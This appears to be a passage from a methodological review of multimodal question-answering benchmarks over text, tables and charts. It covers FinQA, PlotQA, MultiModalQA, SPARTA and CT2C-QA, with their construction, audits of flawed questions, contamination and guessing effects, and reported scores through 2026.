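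According to the annotators' labels, most questions in FinQA and TAT-QA need only the table or only the text. In FinQA, 62% need only the table, 23% only the text and 14% both, although the researchers had encouraged the question writers to use both. In TAT-QA, 32% need both. Someone who reads a financial report for its numbers will find most of them in the table, so natural questions often don't require both.

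Questions that needed both text and a table were the hardest in FinQA, where the best system scored 44% on them and 67% on table-only questions. In TAT-QA, Zhu and colleagues' system did better on questions labelled "both", getting 58% exactly right, than on table-only questions, where it got 48%. This may be because many of the "both" questions didn't need both sources.

### What a chart question adds

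The early chart datasets contain only single-source questions, as the term is used here, because the context is one chart. These questions are difficult because the chart may not print the relevant value.

For *PlotQA*, Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) collected real statistics from the World Bank, government sites and other sources, then used a script to draw 224,377 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots with randomly varied fonts, grid lines, legend positions and colours. Crowd workers wrote 7,000 questions about 1,400 of the charts. The researchers reduced these questions to 74 templates, then filled the templates with different countries, years and quantities to produce 28.9 million questions. That is about 129 per chart, but a model trained on them gets the same 74 patterns repeatedly.

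One question asks for the ratio of the price of diesel in Lebanon in 2010 to the price in 2014. The researchers' system for such questions first locates the bars, labels and legend and reads the printed text. It assigns each bar to the nearest year on the horizontal axis and identifies its country by matching its colour to the legend. It then estimates the bar's value from the axis labels just above and below its top:

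value = a + (b − a) × (h − h_a) / (h_b − h_a)

Here a and b are the values of the lower and upper labels, h_a and h_b are their heights in the image, and h is the height of the bar. If the labels 0.4 and 0.6 are at 100 and 150 pixels and the bar reaches 130 pixels, its value is 0.4 + 0.2 × 30/50, or 0.52. The last step treats all the estimates as a table and calculates the answer from it.

A small error in locating a bar can make the answer wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, the system's box around a bar would pass the usual test for finding objects in photographs, but the system read the bar's value as 760 instead of 680. That 12% error is more than twice PlotQA's 5% tolerance. Ratios can compound these errors. If one price is read 4% too high and another 4% too low, each is within the tolerance, but their ratio is off by about 8%.

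People have the same difficulty. They scored 80.5% overall, and Methani and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to imprecise readings. On questions whose answers had to be worked out and were not in a fixed list, people scored only 58%. The researchers' system scored 22.5% overall, and a model that saw only the question scored 5.4%.

*ChartQA* (2022) replaced scripted charts with real ones. It contains 9,600 questions that people wrote about 4,800 charts, and 23,100 that a program generated for another 17,100. The charts come from the websites of the data company Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. The program was Google's language model T5. It turned human-written summaries of the charts into questions and answers, according to *Transformers Utilization in Chart Understanding* (2024). The human writers concentrated on questions that need several operations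 or refer to the chart's appearance. An invented example is "By how much did the orange line exceed the blue line in 2010?"

Real charts have a more natural design, but reading them often takes less estimation. Many ChartQA charts have values printed on the bars or lines, so a model can answer by reading text in the image. *ChartQAPro* criticises earlier datasets for taking charts from few sources, with little variety of style.

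### Where the scores stand in 2026

Models have improved a great deal on all the datasets with recent results. On HybridQA, exact match (the share of exactly correct answers) has risen from 44% to 60%, and F1 from 51 to 70.5. On OTT-QA, exact match has risen from 27% to 59%. *SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports the newer figures for both. The newer HybridQA result comes from a system built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, so current models may do better. On ChartQA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL had reached 89.5% by 2025.

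The original results on TAT-QA, FinQA and PlotQA came from systems built around small models, so they don't show what current models can do. Current models can easily do the arithmetic in TAT-QA and FinQA. They may still make errors under PlotQA's 5% rule when they estimate unlabelled values, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error on charts with such values was more than 5%.

The 60% score on HybridQA is well below the human score of 88%. Part of the gap may come from how answers are worded, since the F1 score, which gives partial credit, is ten points higher. Another part comes from the questions themselves.

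### An audit of the questions

Park and colleagues re-examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of several datasets and reported error rates of 30% for TAT-QA, 27% for FinQA, 26% for MultiHiertt and 21% for both HybridQA and OTT-QA. MultiHiertt is a 2022 dataset of questions about financial documents that contain several tables with layered headings.

The 27% for FinQA and the 21% for OTT-QA are uncertain. The detailed audit gives 17% for FinQA, and its breakdown by type of error fits 17 questions exactly but not 27. The audit has no separate entry for OTT-QA, so the 21% may be HybridQA's figure, since OTT-QA reuses most of HybridQA's questions.

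Park and colleagues report each type of error as a percentage of the flawed questions. In HybridQA, 52.4% of the flawed questions were labelled as cross-modal but could be answered using one modality. Converting the percentages to question counts makes the datasets easier to compare.

| Dataset | Flawed questions in 100 | One modality is enough | Some correct answers missing | Wrong or unanswerable |
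|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| MultiHiertt | 26 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| HybridQA | 21 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| FinQA | 17 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

TAT-QA has the most flawed questions but the most reliable reference answers. A model can score 99% on it, but a high score is poor evidence that the model combines text with tables. Only 32% of its questions are labelled as using both sources, and if the sample is typical, nearly all of those could be answered from one source alone. The cloud-revenue question is a clear exception. In MultiHiertt, 22 of the 100 reference answers are incomplete, wrong or impossible to derive, so even a perfect model would lose marks on about a fifth of the questions.

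The auditors checked only 100 questions per dataset, so each error rate could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction, and the order of the datasets is uncertain. They were also presenting a rival benchmark, for which they report no errors. Still, the most common fault they found in HybridQA is one that its makers had warned about and tried to filter out.

### Building questions from database queries

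To avoid searching long passages by hand, Park and colleagues build each question and its answer from a database. Their benchmark, SPARTA, is built in five steps and covers basketball, films and medical records.

1. **Store the text as rows.** The basketball database combines six ordinary tables, on subjects such as salaries and awards, with three tables of facts from written game reports. One row might record a player's points and rebounds in one game. Player and team names connect the tables. A program can then search facts from the text in the same way as facts from the tables, but the model under test receives the game reports as prose.

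2. **Write a query from the inside out.** A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. A nested query contains another query whose result it uses, and each such connection counts as a hop. The model writes and runs the innermost query first, then wraps another around it. For one question, the inner query lists the point guards drafted between 2000 and 2005, which comes from a table. The outer query searches the game reports' facts for players on that list who made more than four three-pointers, more than eight field goals and more than one steal in a game. The result is Chris Paul.

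3. **Repair empty results.** If a new condition leaves no rows, the program removes conditions in reverse order until some rows return. It picks one of those rows and uses a database tool to find which condition had excluded it. The language model then rewrites only that condition, for example by lowering a minimum salary from $800,000 to $600,000. This saves much of the work. For 600 nested queries, the full method needed 4,722 calls to the language model, compared with 8,253 without the diagnosis and 13,962 when the model wrote all the nested conditions at once.

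4. **Put the query into words.** A language model turns the finished SQL into an English question. Running the SQL supplies the answer, including every name if there are several.

5. **Have people check it.** Three graduate students who knew SQL corrected the questions. They spent 1,493 minutes on 3,300 questions, or about 27 seconds each. HybridQA's workers took about two minutes to write each question.

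For films and medical records, the researchers instead started with existing databases, kept some tables and used fixed templates to turn the others into passages. The passages and the remaining tables therefore share no facts, which removes the redundancy that the audit had found. However, some SPARTA questions use only tables.

### Why scores fell on SPARTA

Two systems built on GPT-5 scored more than 30 F1 points lower on SPARTA than on HybridQA, even though they received the correct tables and passages. HProPro, which writes and runs a program for each question, fell from 70.5 to 40.4. ODYSSEY, which links table cells and documents into a graph, fell from 69.5 to 35.6. When systems also had to search for the evidence, the best score was 22.6.

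Part of the fall comes from having to combine sources. HProPro scored 45.2 on questions that needed only tables and 16.3 on those that also needed text. ODYSSEY's scores were 39.2 and 28.6. Longer chains also lowered scores, by about half for both systems when nesting went from one level to three.

But SPARTA also differs from HybridQA in size. Its basketball tables average about 3,300 rows and its film tables about 10,000, compared with 16 in HybridQA. ODYSSEY scored 54.2 on the medical questions, where no table has more than 200 rows, and under 30 on the other two subjects. Nearly half of SPARTA's questions have no nesting. The 30-point fall therefore reflects large tables and long chains as well as the difficulty of reasoning across text and tables. Both systems were also designed for one small table at a time, and the researchers adapted them only slightly.

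### What is lost when questions start from SQL

Questions generated from database queries can cover only what the database has columns for. Game reports also explain why a team lost or how an injury changed a match, but questions about those things can't be generated from a table of points and rebounds. The film and medical datasets are more limited because their passages are written from templates. Doing well on them shows that a model can recover database rows from formulaic sentences, which is easier than reading a real medical note.

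SPARTA's questions can also be odd. One asks for the birth years of players with a slow enough agility run, a fast enough sprint, more than ten field goals and more than eight rebounds. Another, about an actor's films, excludes one title by name for no apparent reason. Raters found the generated queries much more natural than ones made by filling templates at random, but that is a weak baseline. The awkward wording doesn't seem to be what makes SPARTA hard. When people rephrased 100 questions, HProPro's F1 score only went from 45.2 to 45.0.

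A more serious problem is that a model may not need every hop in the SQL to answer the question. One question asks which centres are taller than the average point guard drafted after 1990 and had more than eight rebounds in a game. Centres are usually the tallest players on a team, so the height condition excludes almost nobody, and a model can get the right answer without calculating the average. The repair step guarantees that a query returns something, but Park and colleagues describe no test of whether each condition changes the result. An easy test would be to rerun the query with each condition removed in turn.

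The table compares the datasets. Its last column gives the best model score mentioned above for each dataset, and the year of that result. The scores use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Dataset | Context | Questions | Who wrote them | Joint questions | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | A Wikipedia table and linked passages | 69,611 | Crowd workers | All, by design | 70.5 F1 (2026) |
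| OTT-QA | 400,000 tables and 5 million passages | 45,841 | Crowd workers | Most | 59% exact match (2026) |
| TAT-QA | A table and paragraphs from a company report | 16,552 | Finance students | 32%, by label | 58.0 F1 (2021) |
| FinQA | A page of a company report | 8,281 | Finance professionals | 14%, by label | 61.2% (2021) |
| PlotQA | A chart drawn by a script | 28.9 million | Templates based on crowd workers' questions | None | 22.5% (2019) |
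| ChartQA | A chart from a website | 32,700 | People (9,600) and a language model (23,100) | None | 89.5% (2025) |
| SPARTA | Large tables and passages | 3,300 | Language models, with human checks | Some | 40.4 F1 (2026) |

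## How did the first datasets combine text, tables and pictures?

Two early datasets combined text, tables and pictures from Wikipedia. *ManyModalQA* (Hannan, Jain and Bansal, 2020) tests whether a model can work out which of the three contains an answer. *MultiModalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model can combine evidence from more than one of them.

### Hiding where the answer is

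ManyModalQA has 10,190 questions about simplified Wikipedia pages. Each page has text together with a table, a picture or both. Every answer is a single word and comes from only one source, which is text for 3,789 questions, a table for 3,528 and a picture for 2,873.

Hannan and colleagues wanted questions whose wording doesn't reveal where the answer is. Long instructions would have discouraged crowd workers, so they presented the job as a game in which the worker tries to fool a question-answering robot. One worker asked what colour communion clothes usually are, which sounds like a question about a picture, but the answer is in the text. Another asked how many electoral votes Mississippi had in 1824, and that answer is in a picture. Three more workers then answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least two of them agreed.

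To measure how well the wording hid the source, the researchers trained a small model to predict the modality from the question alone. It was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% on a mixture of three older datasets, one for each modality. A newer language model scored 81.4% and 95.4%, so the wording still usually revealed the source. Some questions misled the model, such as one about the colour of a church's stone, whose answer was only in the text. But a wrong prediction isn't always harmful, because the same answer may appear in another modality.

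The researchers' full system predicted whether each question needed text, a table or a picture, passed it to the matching model, and answered 39.7% correctly. When they gave it the correct modality, accuracy rose only to 46.3%, while people scored 91.6%. Most of the system's errors came from misreading the evidence rather than choosing the wrong source. It had particular trouble with pictures, scoring 29% on them even with the correct modality.

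Hannan and colleagues also asked crowd workers to write questions that needed text, tables and pictures together, but the workers found these extremely hard to write. Talmor and colleagues avoided this problem by having software combine simple questions into complex ones.

### Building joint questions from simple ones

Each MultiModalQA context starts from a table. English Wikipedia had about 3 million tables in January 2020, and Talmor and colleagues kept the 700,000 that had 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated images. The finished dataset uses 11,022 of them.

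As in HybridQA, links in a table's cells connect it to other evidence. A cell might link to the article on a film, for example, where the main picture is usually the poster. The researchers collected 57,713 images, of which only 889 were inside the tables. To find relevant text, they took questions from three existing reading datasets and matched them to tables that shared a person, place or work. This gave them 12,623 text questions, each with an answer and one or two supporting paragraphs.

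Software wrote the table questions from templates, such as which cells in one column go with a given value in another. Crowd workers wrote the picture questions. Questions about a single picture had to concern a lasting feature, so a worker could ask what the Statue of Liberty is holding but not what colour the sky is behind it. Other questions were about all the pictures in a table column, such as which of several statues include a horse.

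The software then joined these questions with three operations.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | Replaces a name in one question with a second question that has that name as its answer | "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?" |
| Intersect | Joins two questions that have lists as answers, and keeps what is on both lists | "Who was born in Hawaii and is the parent of Sasha Obama?" |
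| Compare | Takes two questions that each lead to a row of the table, and compares the rows by date or number | Which is newer, the Apollo rocket or the Gemini rocket? |

There are 16 templates. Four use a single source (text, a table, one picture or a column of pictures), and the other twelve combine these using the three operations.

The combined questions were clumsy, so the researchers paid crowd workers to rephrase them. One worker rewrote each question and up to three others checked it. Workers earned a bonus for changing the original wording enough, and another if a baseline model answered their first version correctly but failed on their revision. Each question cost $0.33 on average, or about $10,000 for the whole dataset.

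Finally, the researchers added distractors. Every context has ten paragraphs, of which only one or two are needed. They used a search model to pick the others by similarity to the question, and excluded any that contained the exact answer. Questions about a single picture also come with up to 15 irrelevant pictures. The researchers don't describe checking whether a text answer also appears in the table.

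### One question, step by step

One question in the dataset concerns the actor Ben Piazza. Which of his films is older, the one featuring Sylvester Stallone's son or the one with half a woman's face on its poster? It combines the three modalities as follows:

1. A paragraph about Stallone's son names his first film as *Rocky V*.
2. The posters show that the film with half a woman's face is *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*.
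3. Compose puts these two descriptions in place of film titles in questions about Piazza's filmography. Each description now leads to a row of the table.
4. Compare looks up the two rows in the year column, finds 1990 and 1970, and returns *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*.

A model needs the poster to identify the second film, but it can narrow down the answer without it. The paragraph about Stallone's son gives the year of *Rocky V*, which is also in the table. Of the nine films that Talmor and colleagues show from the table, seven are older than *Rocky V* and only one is newer. From the text and table alone, a model can therefore infer that the answer is probably the film on the poster. That leaves seven titles to guess from, or fewer if the model has memorized any of the posters.

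### What the first results showed

MultiModalQA has 29,918 questions, of which 35.7% are cross-modal, meaning they need more than one of text, tables and images. Talmor and colleagues examined 50 questions that combined several steps and judged that 46 required all of them. Three were too easy, for example because the question asked for a year and the context contained only one. In the last, one part of the question was enough to identify the answer.

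The table gives F1 scores on the cross-modal questions in the test set.

| System | What it could use | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only model | No context | 19.5 |
| Single-hop baseline | The modality where it expected the final answer | 38.2 |
| Best model | Up to two modalities, one after the other | 51.7 |
| People | Everything | 90.1 |

The gain from 38.2 to 51.7 is good evidence that combining sources helps on many questions. But 38.2 is high for a system that never combined any, and the best model still scored 37.4 on the whole question when its first step was wrong. Guessing probably explains part of this. Talmor and colleagues point out that a comparison question has only two possible answers, one of which usually appears in the question, so a model can get half of the comparison questions right by chance.

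Unlike in ManyModalQA, the wording of a question in MultiModalQA shows which kinds of source contain the evidence. Words such as "poster" and "logo" point to a picture, and a classifier given only the question identified the correct template out of 16 about 91% of the time. Because the kinds of source are easy to identify, MultiModalQA mainly tests how well a system uses them.

Talmor and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't come from a natural source. Few people who want to know a film's age would identify it as the one with half a face on its poster. The questions are also concentrated on films (36%) and television (19%). The researchers defend their method by saying that it is cheap, works at scale and lets them control the kinds of question they create.

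The stronger argument for generating questions with software is control. The software records how it built each question, so researchers can compare scores across templates and see which combinations a model gets wrong most often. This control doesn't make a high score a good predictor of how well the model would answer questions from real users.

### Why could GPT-4o answer without the pictures?

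Only one of the 16 templates uses text, a table and a picture together, and it accounts for 0.8% of the dataset. The Piazza question is an example. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 205 such questions, and it scored 43.4% by exact match without the pictures and 63.4% with them.

Kim and colleagues blame contamination, and one of their examples supports this explanation. GPT-4o correctly answered "Milwaukee Admirals" to a question that refers to a team with a skull on its logo, without seeing the logo. The model needed only information about the logo's appearance, which many hockey fans know.

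However, guessing could explain most of the 43.4%. The template compares two candidates, one identified through text and the other through a picture. Without the picture, a model can still find the text candidate. If that candidate is the right answer half the time, a model that always names it will score up to 50% without remembering any picture. Kim and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a baseline that picks a random word from the question, text or table and scores 0%, but this baseline is far too weak for a question with two candidates.

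The table also contains clues to the answer. If the question asks which film came first and the text candidate is the oldest in the table, the pictures cannot change the answer. If almost every other film is older, as in the Piazza example, the text candidate is probably wrong. A model that uses the dates can therefore do better than one that always names the text candidate.

The published scores can't separate memory from guessing. A better test would count only the questions whose answer is the candidate in the picture, because a model with no relevant memories should get very few of these right without the picture. The Milwaukee Admirals example shows that memory helps at least sometimes, but not how often.

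GPT-4o could have guessed some answers, which makes the 63.4% less impressive, although exact match may have rejected some correct answers that it worded differently. Guessing also weakens the contrast with FCMR, where GPT-4o fell almost to chance without the charts, because an FCMR item has eight possible answers instead of two and is harder to guess.

### Results in 2026

Current scores on both datasets depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *EDMA*, Mezzi, Massacci and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models with ordinary prompts and with their own search method. The table shows their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

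| Dataset | Method | Exact match | F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModalQA | Direct answer | 60.8 | 70.5 | 82.7 |
| MultiModalQA | Step-by-step reasoning | 61.4 | 72.3 | 87.4 |
| MultiModalQA | EDMA | 82.8 | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| ManyModalQA | Direct answer | 70.0 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
| ManyModalQA | Step-by-step reasoning | 56.0 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| ManyModalQA | EDMA | 82.0 | 82.4 | 90.0 |

EDMA first lists the requirements that an answer must meet. If the question asks which state on Contour Airlines' list of destinations has a tall metal arch by a river, the answer must be a state, be on the list and have the arch. The model checks each table row, paragraph and picture against these requirements, then uses what it finds in one modality to narrow the candidates in another. In this example, it identifies St. Louis from a picture and finds Missouri in the matching table row.

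To choose between possible routes to an answer, EDMA calculates how sharply each one divides the candidates. If *k* of *n* candidates fit the evidence, the score is

H = 1 − (k/n)² − ((n − k)/n)²

and the method prefers the lowest value. Five matches out of ten give 0.5 and one out of ten gives 0.18. The formula has an odd property, which is that nine matches out of ten also give 0.18, even though nine candidates remain.

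EDMA improves Claude's exact-match score on MultiModalQA by more than 21 points over step-by-step reasoning, but improves the judge's score by only 1.5 points, so most of the gain seems to come from shorter or more standard answers. On ManyModalQA, the judge rates the direct answers higher than EDMA's. EDMA also needs about 165 model calls per question and, for Claude, costs more than four times as much as a single prompt.

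On ManyModalQA, a judge score of 93.0 is about level with the hand-marked human accuracy of 91.6%. The comparison is rough, because Mezzi and colleagues' exact-match scores for this dataset are all even percentages, which suggests that they used only 50 questions. On MultiModalQA, people correctly answered 94.5% of a small sample, also marked by hand, so the gap between Claude and people is smaller with Claude's judge score of 88.9 than with exact match. Stronger models now exist and may have closed that gap.

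Scores also differ widely between types of question. In *VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% overall on MultiModalQA by exact match. It scored 79% on table questions, 75% on text questions and 64% on questions about one picture, but 35% on questions about a column of pictures. On questions that combined several steps, it scored 72%.

Joint questions were therefore much easier for Gemini than single-source questions about a column of pictures, so the number of modalities is a poor guide to difficulty. To answer a question about a column of pictures, the model has to check every picture, and if several match, leaving one out makes the whole answer wrong. In a joint question, the table or text often narrows the choice, and comparisons leave only two candidates.

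### What changes when charts replace pictures

In MultiModalQA, the model usually uses a picture to identify what a question is about, such as the film with a certain poster. A picture can also supply a visible detail, such as the object a statue is holding. The dates and amounts for comparisons come from the table. A chart's labels, by contrast, already name the companies, countries or sectors, so the model usually has to read a quantity or a trend from the chart.

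The same operations also work with charts. Compose can produce a question about how many people work in the sector with the highest profits, where a chart shows the profits and a table gives the staff numbers. Compare can use two bars in a chart without looking up either value in a table. But a chart is much more likely than a poster to repeat information from the rest of the page. Few film articles describe the faces on a poster, whereas a statistics office often prints the same figures in a sentence, a table and a chart.

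A model may answer a question about a famous arch or logo from memory, because many people have described it online and a few words in the question may be enough to identify it. The model is less likely to have memorised a particular monthly figure, unless the figure was widely reported.

A model that mistakes one film for another looks up the wrong row and gets every later step wrong, but a slightly misread bar often does no harm unless the question depends on its exact value. Replacing pictures with charts therefore makes precise reading more important. It also requires designers to check that the plotted values don't appear in the text or tables before calling a question joint.

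## How is a dataset built from a statistics office's web pages?

A statistics office is a convenient source of text, tables and charts on the same subject. Zhao and colleagues built CT2C-QA from 200 web pages of China's National Bureau of Statistics. Language models wrote all 9,981 questions, and people checked about half of them.

### Choosing the pages

The researchers chose 200 of more than 1,000 public pages. They call the 200 "selectively sourced" but don't give their criteria, so it is unclear how well the sample represents what the bureau publishes.

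Official statistics are useful for building benchmarks because the pages are free, specialists wrote them, and the figures in a sentence usually match those in the table below it. *T2R-bench* (2025), which tests whether models can write reports from tables, and *ReasonTabQA* (2026), which tests question answering over tables, both list the same nine public websites as sources, including the bureau's. Training a model on one benchmark's tables could therefore teach it facts that another benchmark tests.

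The pages are also likely to be in the training data of general models, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a blind test.

Using a single office also limits variety. CT2C-QA has line, bar, pie and combined bar-and-line charts, but they all come from one publisher. ChartQAPro criticised earlier chart datasets for relying on too few sources, and the criticism applies to CT2C-QA too.

### Turning a page into files

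The researchers converted each page from HTML to Markdown and replaced its tables and charts with numbered labels. They stored the tables separately and linked each chart's label to an image file on their own storage and to a copy on an image-hosting site. Because the tables and charts are separate from the text, it is easy to withhold either from a model and measure the effect.

HTML is a good starting point because it records the structure of a table. *HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) takes about half of its 3,597 tables from Statistics Canada and the US National Science Foundation. It leaves out several other agencies that publish their reports only as PDFs, because a table's layers of headings are hard to recover from a PDF.

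Zhao and colleagues gave up part of this advantage when they wrote tables as tuples without the elements that mark hierarchy. Different columns can then have the same name, as in the mining table.

Nearly all of HiTab's tables have layered headings, and a method designed for flat tables answered only 29.2% of HiTab's questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues reached 45.1% with a method that used the layered headings, but it also learned from links annotators had made between sentences and cells, so the headings explain only part of the gain.

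It is unclear whether the tables stored in CT2C-QA have permanently lost their upper headings. Zhao and colleagues describe the conversion to tuples both as a step in building the dataset and as a task for the system that answers the questions. If they kept the HTML, other researchers could restore the headings.

### Writing the questions with language models

Statistical releases don't come with questions, so Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write questions and answers about the text and tables. For the charts, they used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They told the models to favor questions whose answers are numbers or names over yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer by guessing.

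Model calls for writing and checking cost about $800, or 8 cents per question, compared with 33 cents for MultiModalQA. The 8 cents doesn't include the time of the people who checked the answers.

A model can also write questions that give away too much or too little. One question asks for the growth rate in November 2022 in the chart of power generation and average daily production. This wording reveals that the answer is in a chart and nearly gives the chart's title, so a model answering the question hardly has to search. The crowd workers who wrote the questions for ManyModalQA had to hide the source, and they often failed too. Another question asks what percentage of total value added comes from agriculture, forestry, animal husbandry and fishery. It doesn't say which total or which year, so it can't be understood without the page it was written from.

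Another problem is that the researchers' own answering system runs on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that wrote and checked the questions. A question that is ambiguous to a person may be easier for the model that wrote it, because that model is likely to interpret the wording the same way again.

The questions depend heavily on the instructions, which Zhao and colleagues don't publish. One prompt from *CFBenchmark-MM* (2025), a benchmark on Chinese financial charts, gives the model a written description of a chart and tells it to decide first whether the description suits questions about data. If so, the model must write two multiple-choice questions whose answers can be found directly in the description, with options that are not too close in value. A reader can tell from this prompt that the questions will mostly be look-ups, and that a rough reading of the chart will often be enough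 to answer them.

Cheng and colleagues derived their questions from sentences that analysts had written about each table, rather than inventing them. For example, an analyst wrote that teaching assistantships were the most common main source of support for master's students, and an annotator turned this into a question about which source was the main one. The questions in *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives* (Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues, 2025) also come from analysts' own accounts, in notebooks that combine charts with commentary.

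Questions made this way are about things an expert thought worth mentioning. The method would work less well with whole pages, because the page would still contain the sentence behind each question. Unless the designers removed that sentence, the text would repeat the evidence needed to answer a question about a table.

### Checking the answers

Zhao and colleagues first checked 5% of the questions by hand and used the results to plan the remaining checks. People then checked every chart question and a random 25% of the text and table questions. GPT-4 checked the other 75%, and people corrected the errors found.

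Concentrating on the charts made sense because a model that writes a question about a chart must also read the chart to answer it. If the model misreads a bar, the wrong value becomes the reference answer.

However, people checked only about 47% of the dataset, or 4,700 questions. These were the chart questions (29.8% of the total) and a quarter of the rest (another 17.6%). The other 53% depend on GPT-4's checks. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many errors they found in the first 5%, or how often GPT-4 missed an error, which they could have measured by having it check the questions that people had already checked.

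Seven graduate researchers in AI spent a total of 153 hours on this work, including corrections, which is less than two minutes for each question they checked. That is enough time to confirm a number in a known cell, but not much time to search a page with several tables and charts for a second place where the answer appears.

Cheng and colleagues spent far more time on a dataset of similar size. Their 18 annotators worked 2,400 hours to produce 10,672 questions, or about 13 minutes per question. That time included finding and revising the sentences and linking them to cells. Two experienced annotators reviewed everything at the end.

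A program can also do some of the checking. In *ARQA*, Wang and Balloccu had models generate about 2,500 questions on car companies' annual reports, then used fixed rules to verify and recompute the answers. Experts reviewed all the questions. Rules like these would suit CT2C-QA's table questions, since a program can confirm that a number is in the right cell or recalculate a difference. They would help less with chart questions, because the pages supply charts as images without the underlying data.

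Zhao and colleagues could also have estimated how many reference answers are wrong, because they had three people answer each of 300 test questions to measure human performance. But they scored one person's answer against the other two's instead of against the reference answer. The score measures agreement between people, and a wrong reference answer would not lower it.

### Where the answers are

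The questions cover 15 fields, including industry, energy and sport. The table shows where their answers are found. Its examples paraphrase Zhao and colleagues' translations.

| Source of the answer | Share | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 33.4% | Value added of culture and related industries in 2021 | 5,238.5 billion yuan |
| Table | 36.8% | Share of farming, forestry and fishery in total value added | 47.2% |
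| Chart | 29.8% | Growth in power generation in November 2022 | 0.1% |
| Text or table | 18.6% | Share of cultural services in the value added of culture and related industries in 2021 | 64.0% |
| Text or chart | 5.1% | Change in coal imports in November 2022 from the month before | Decline |
| Table or chart | 4.2% | Growth in cement output in November 2022 | −4.7 |

The shares for text, table and chart add up to 100%, so each question is probably counted once, under the source it came from. The other three rows, which Zhao and colleagues call "common", count some of the same questions again. These questions have redundant evidence, so a model does not have to combine two sources to answer them.

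CT2C-QA has no category for questions that require two sources at once, although the paper describes the dataset as testing reasoning across text, tables and charts and criticises earlier systems that could not handle such questions. In every category it reports, the answer is either in one source or repeated in several, and the paper's own answering system finishes by selecting the answer from one modality. The dataset therefore mainly tests whether a model can find the evidence on a page.

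Finding the answer can still be hard, because the model often has to choose between several tables with similar headings, then find the right row, column and period. This is easier when the answer appears in more than one place on the page, but that repetition also makes a score weaker evidence that a model can read charts. A model that cannot read charts could answer the 70.2% of questions that came from text or tables, plus any chart questions whose answers are elsewhere on the page, for a score of up to 79.5%.

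The true amount of redundancy may be higher. Zhao and colleagues noticed during checking that some questions had the same answer in different modalities, but they don't describe a systematic search for such cases. They may have missed some, since a model did most of the checking on text and tables and the people worked quickly.

Redundancy also makes it hard to tell which skill a question tests. In a sample of questions, 24% involved differences or comparisons and 17% involved analysing or choosing categories. The question about coal imports appears to be a comparison, and a model that uses the chart must compare two months. But if the text already states that imports fell, a model can copy the word from the text.

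Among the answers that don't contain a number, the largest groups are industries such as manufacturing (23.3%) and statistical terms such as "growth rate" (18.4%). Another 12.6% describe how a value changed, such as "decline". These answers make up about 5% of the whole dataset, and a model can guess many of them because a value usually either rose or fell.

### Counts that disagree

Zhao and colleagues give two different counts of the tables and charts in the same 200 pages. The introduction to their paper lists 796 tables and 1,051 charts, while the section on the data lists 369 tables and 494 charts.

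| | Introduction | Data section |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 796 | 369 |
| Tables per page | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Charts | 1,051 | 494 |
| Charts per page | 5.3 | 2.5 |

The difference affects how hard the task is, because a model has to choose among nine tables and charts on an average page under the larger counts, but only four under the smaller ones.

The question counts don't add up either. The data section lists 3,335 text questions, 3,681 table questions and 1,051 chart questions, which makes 8,067 instead of 9,981. The chart figure is almost certainly wrong. It would make chart questions 10.5% of the dataset, but the published share is 29.8%. It also matches the number of charts given in the introduction, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. A figure of 2,965 would give the correct total and match the published shares to within about 0.1 percentage points.

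If there are 2,965 chart questions, the smaller counts of tables and charts are more likely to be the ones the questions were based on. They give averages of 9.98 questions per table and 6.00 per chart, which would fit if the researchers had asked the models for ten questions about each table and six about each chart. The larger counts may include tables and charts on the pages that have no questions of their own, but Zhao and colleagues don't confirm this explanation.

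The researchers classify 50.5% of answers as numerical and 40.9% as non-numerical, but do not explain the remaining 8.6%. They say they separated the two groups by checking whether the answer contained a number, yet one of their examples of a non-numerical answer is "16-25mm".

### Are any of the questions unanswerable?

According to the paper's abstract, the answer to a question might not exist. Unanswerable questions would be useful because a model could get them right only by recognising that the page lacks the information. For example, the mining page's second table has a row for mining but doesn't give its total profit. A model asked for that profit would fail if it always returned a number from the nearest row.

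Zhao and colleagues do not report how many questions are unanswerable. The only sign of them is "Unknown", given as an example answer in the "other" category. That category contains 8.7% of the non-numerical answers, or about 355 questions, some of which may be answerable. The unexplained 8.6% of answers could include more unanswerable questions, but the paper gives no evidence that it does. Readers therefore cannot tell whether CT2C-QA tests the ability to recognize such questions to any meaningful extent.

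Zhao and colleagues wrote that they would release the data and code later, but the paper has no link to either. Without the data, other researchers can't count the unanswerable questions, measure redundancy or check the reference answers.

### Linking the numbers on a page

CT2C-QA is the first question-answering dataset to integrate text, tables and charts, as Zhao and colleagues' comparison with earlier work shows. They describe it more broadly as the first dataset to integrate the three, but Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already done so in *TTC-QuAli*, using pages from Statistics Canada. Their dataset has no questions, and a model must instead link each quantity in the text to the table cells or chart elements that express it.

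This task, known as quantity alignment, began with text and tables. *Bridging Quantities in Tables and Text* (Ibrahim, Riedewald and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to help readers move between an explanation and the numbers behind it. Writers round numbers, add them up and calculate new ones, so matching identical numbers isn't enough. The resulting system, *BriQ*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, scores the possible links and then evaluates them together, so that one link can help decide another.

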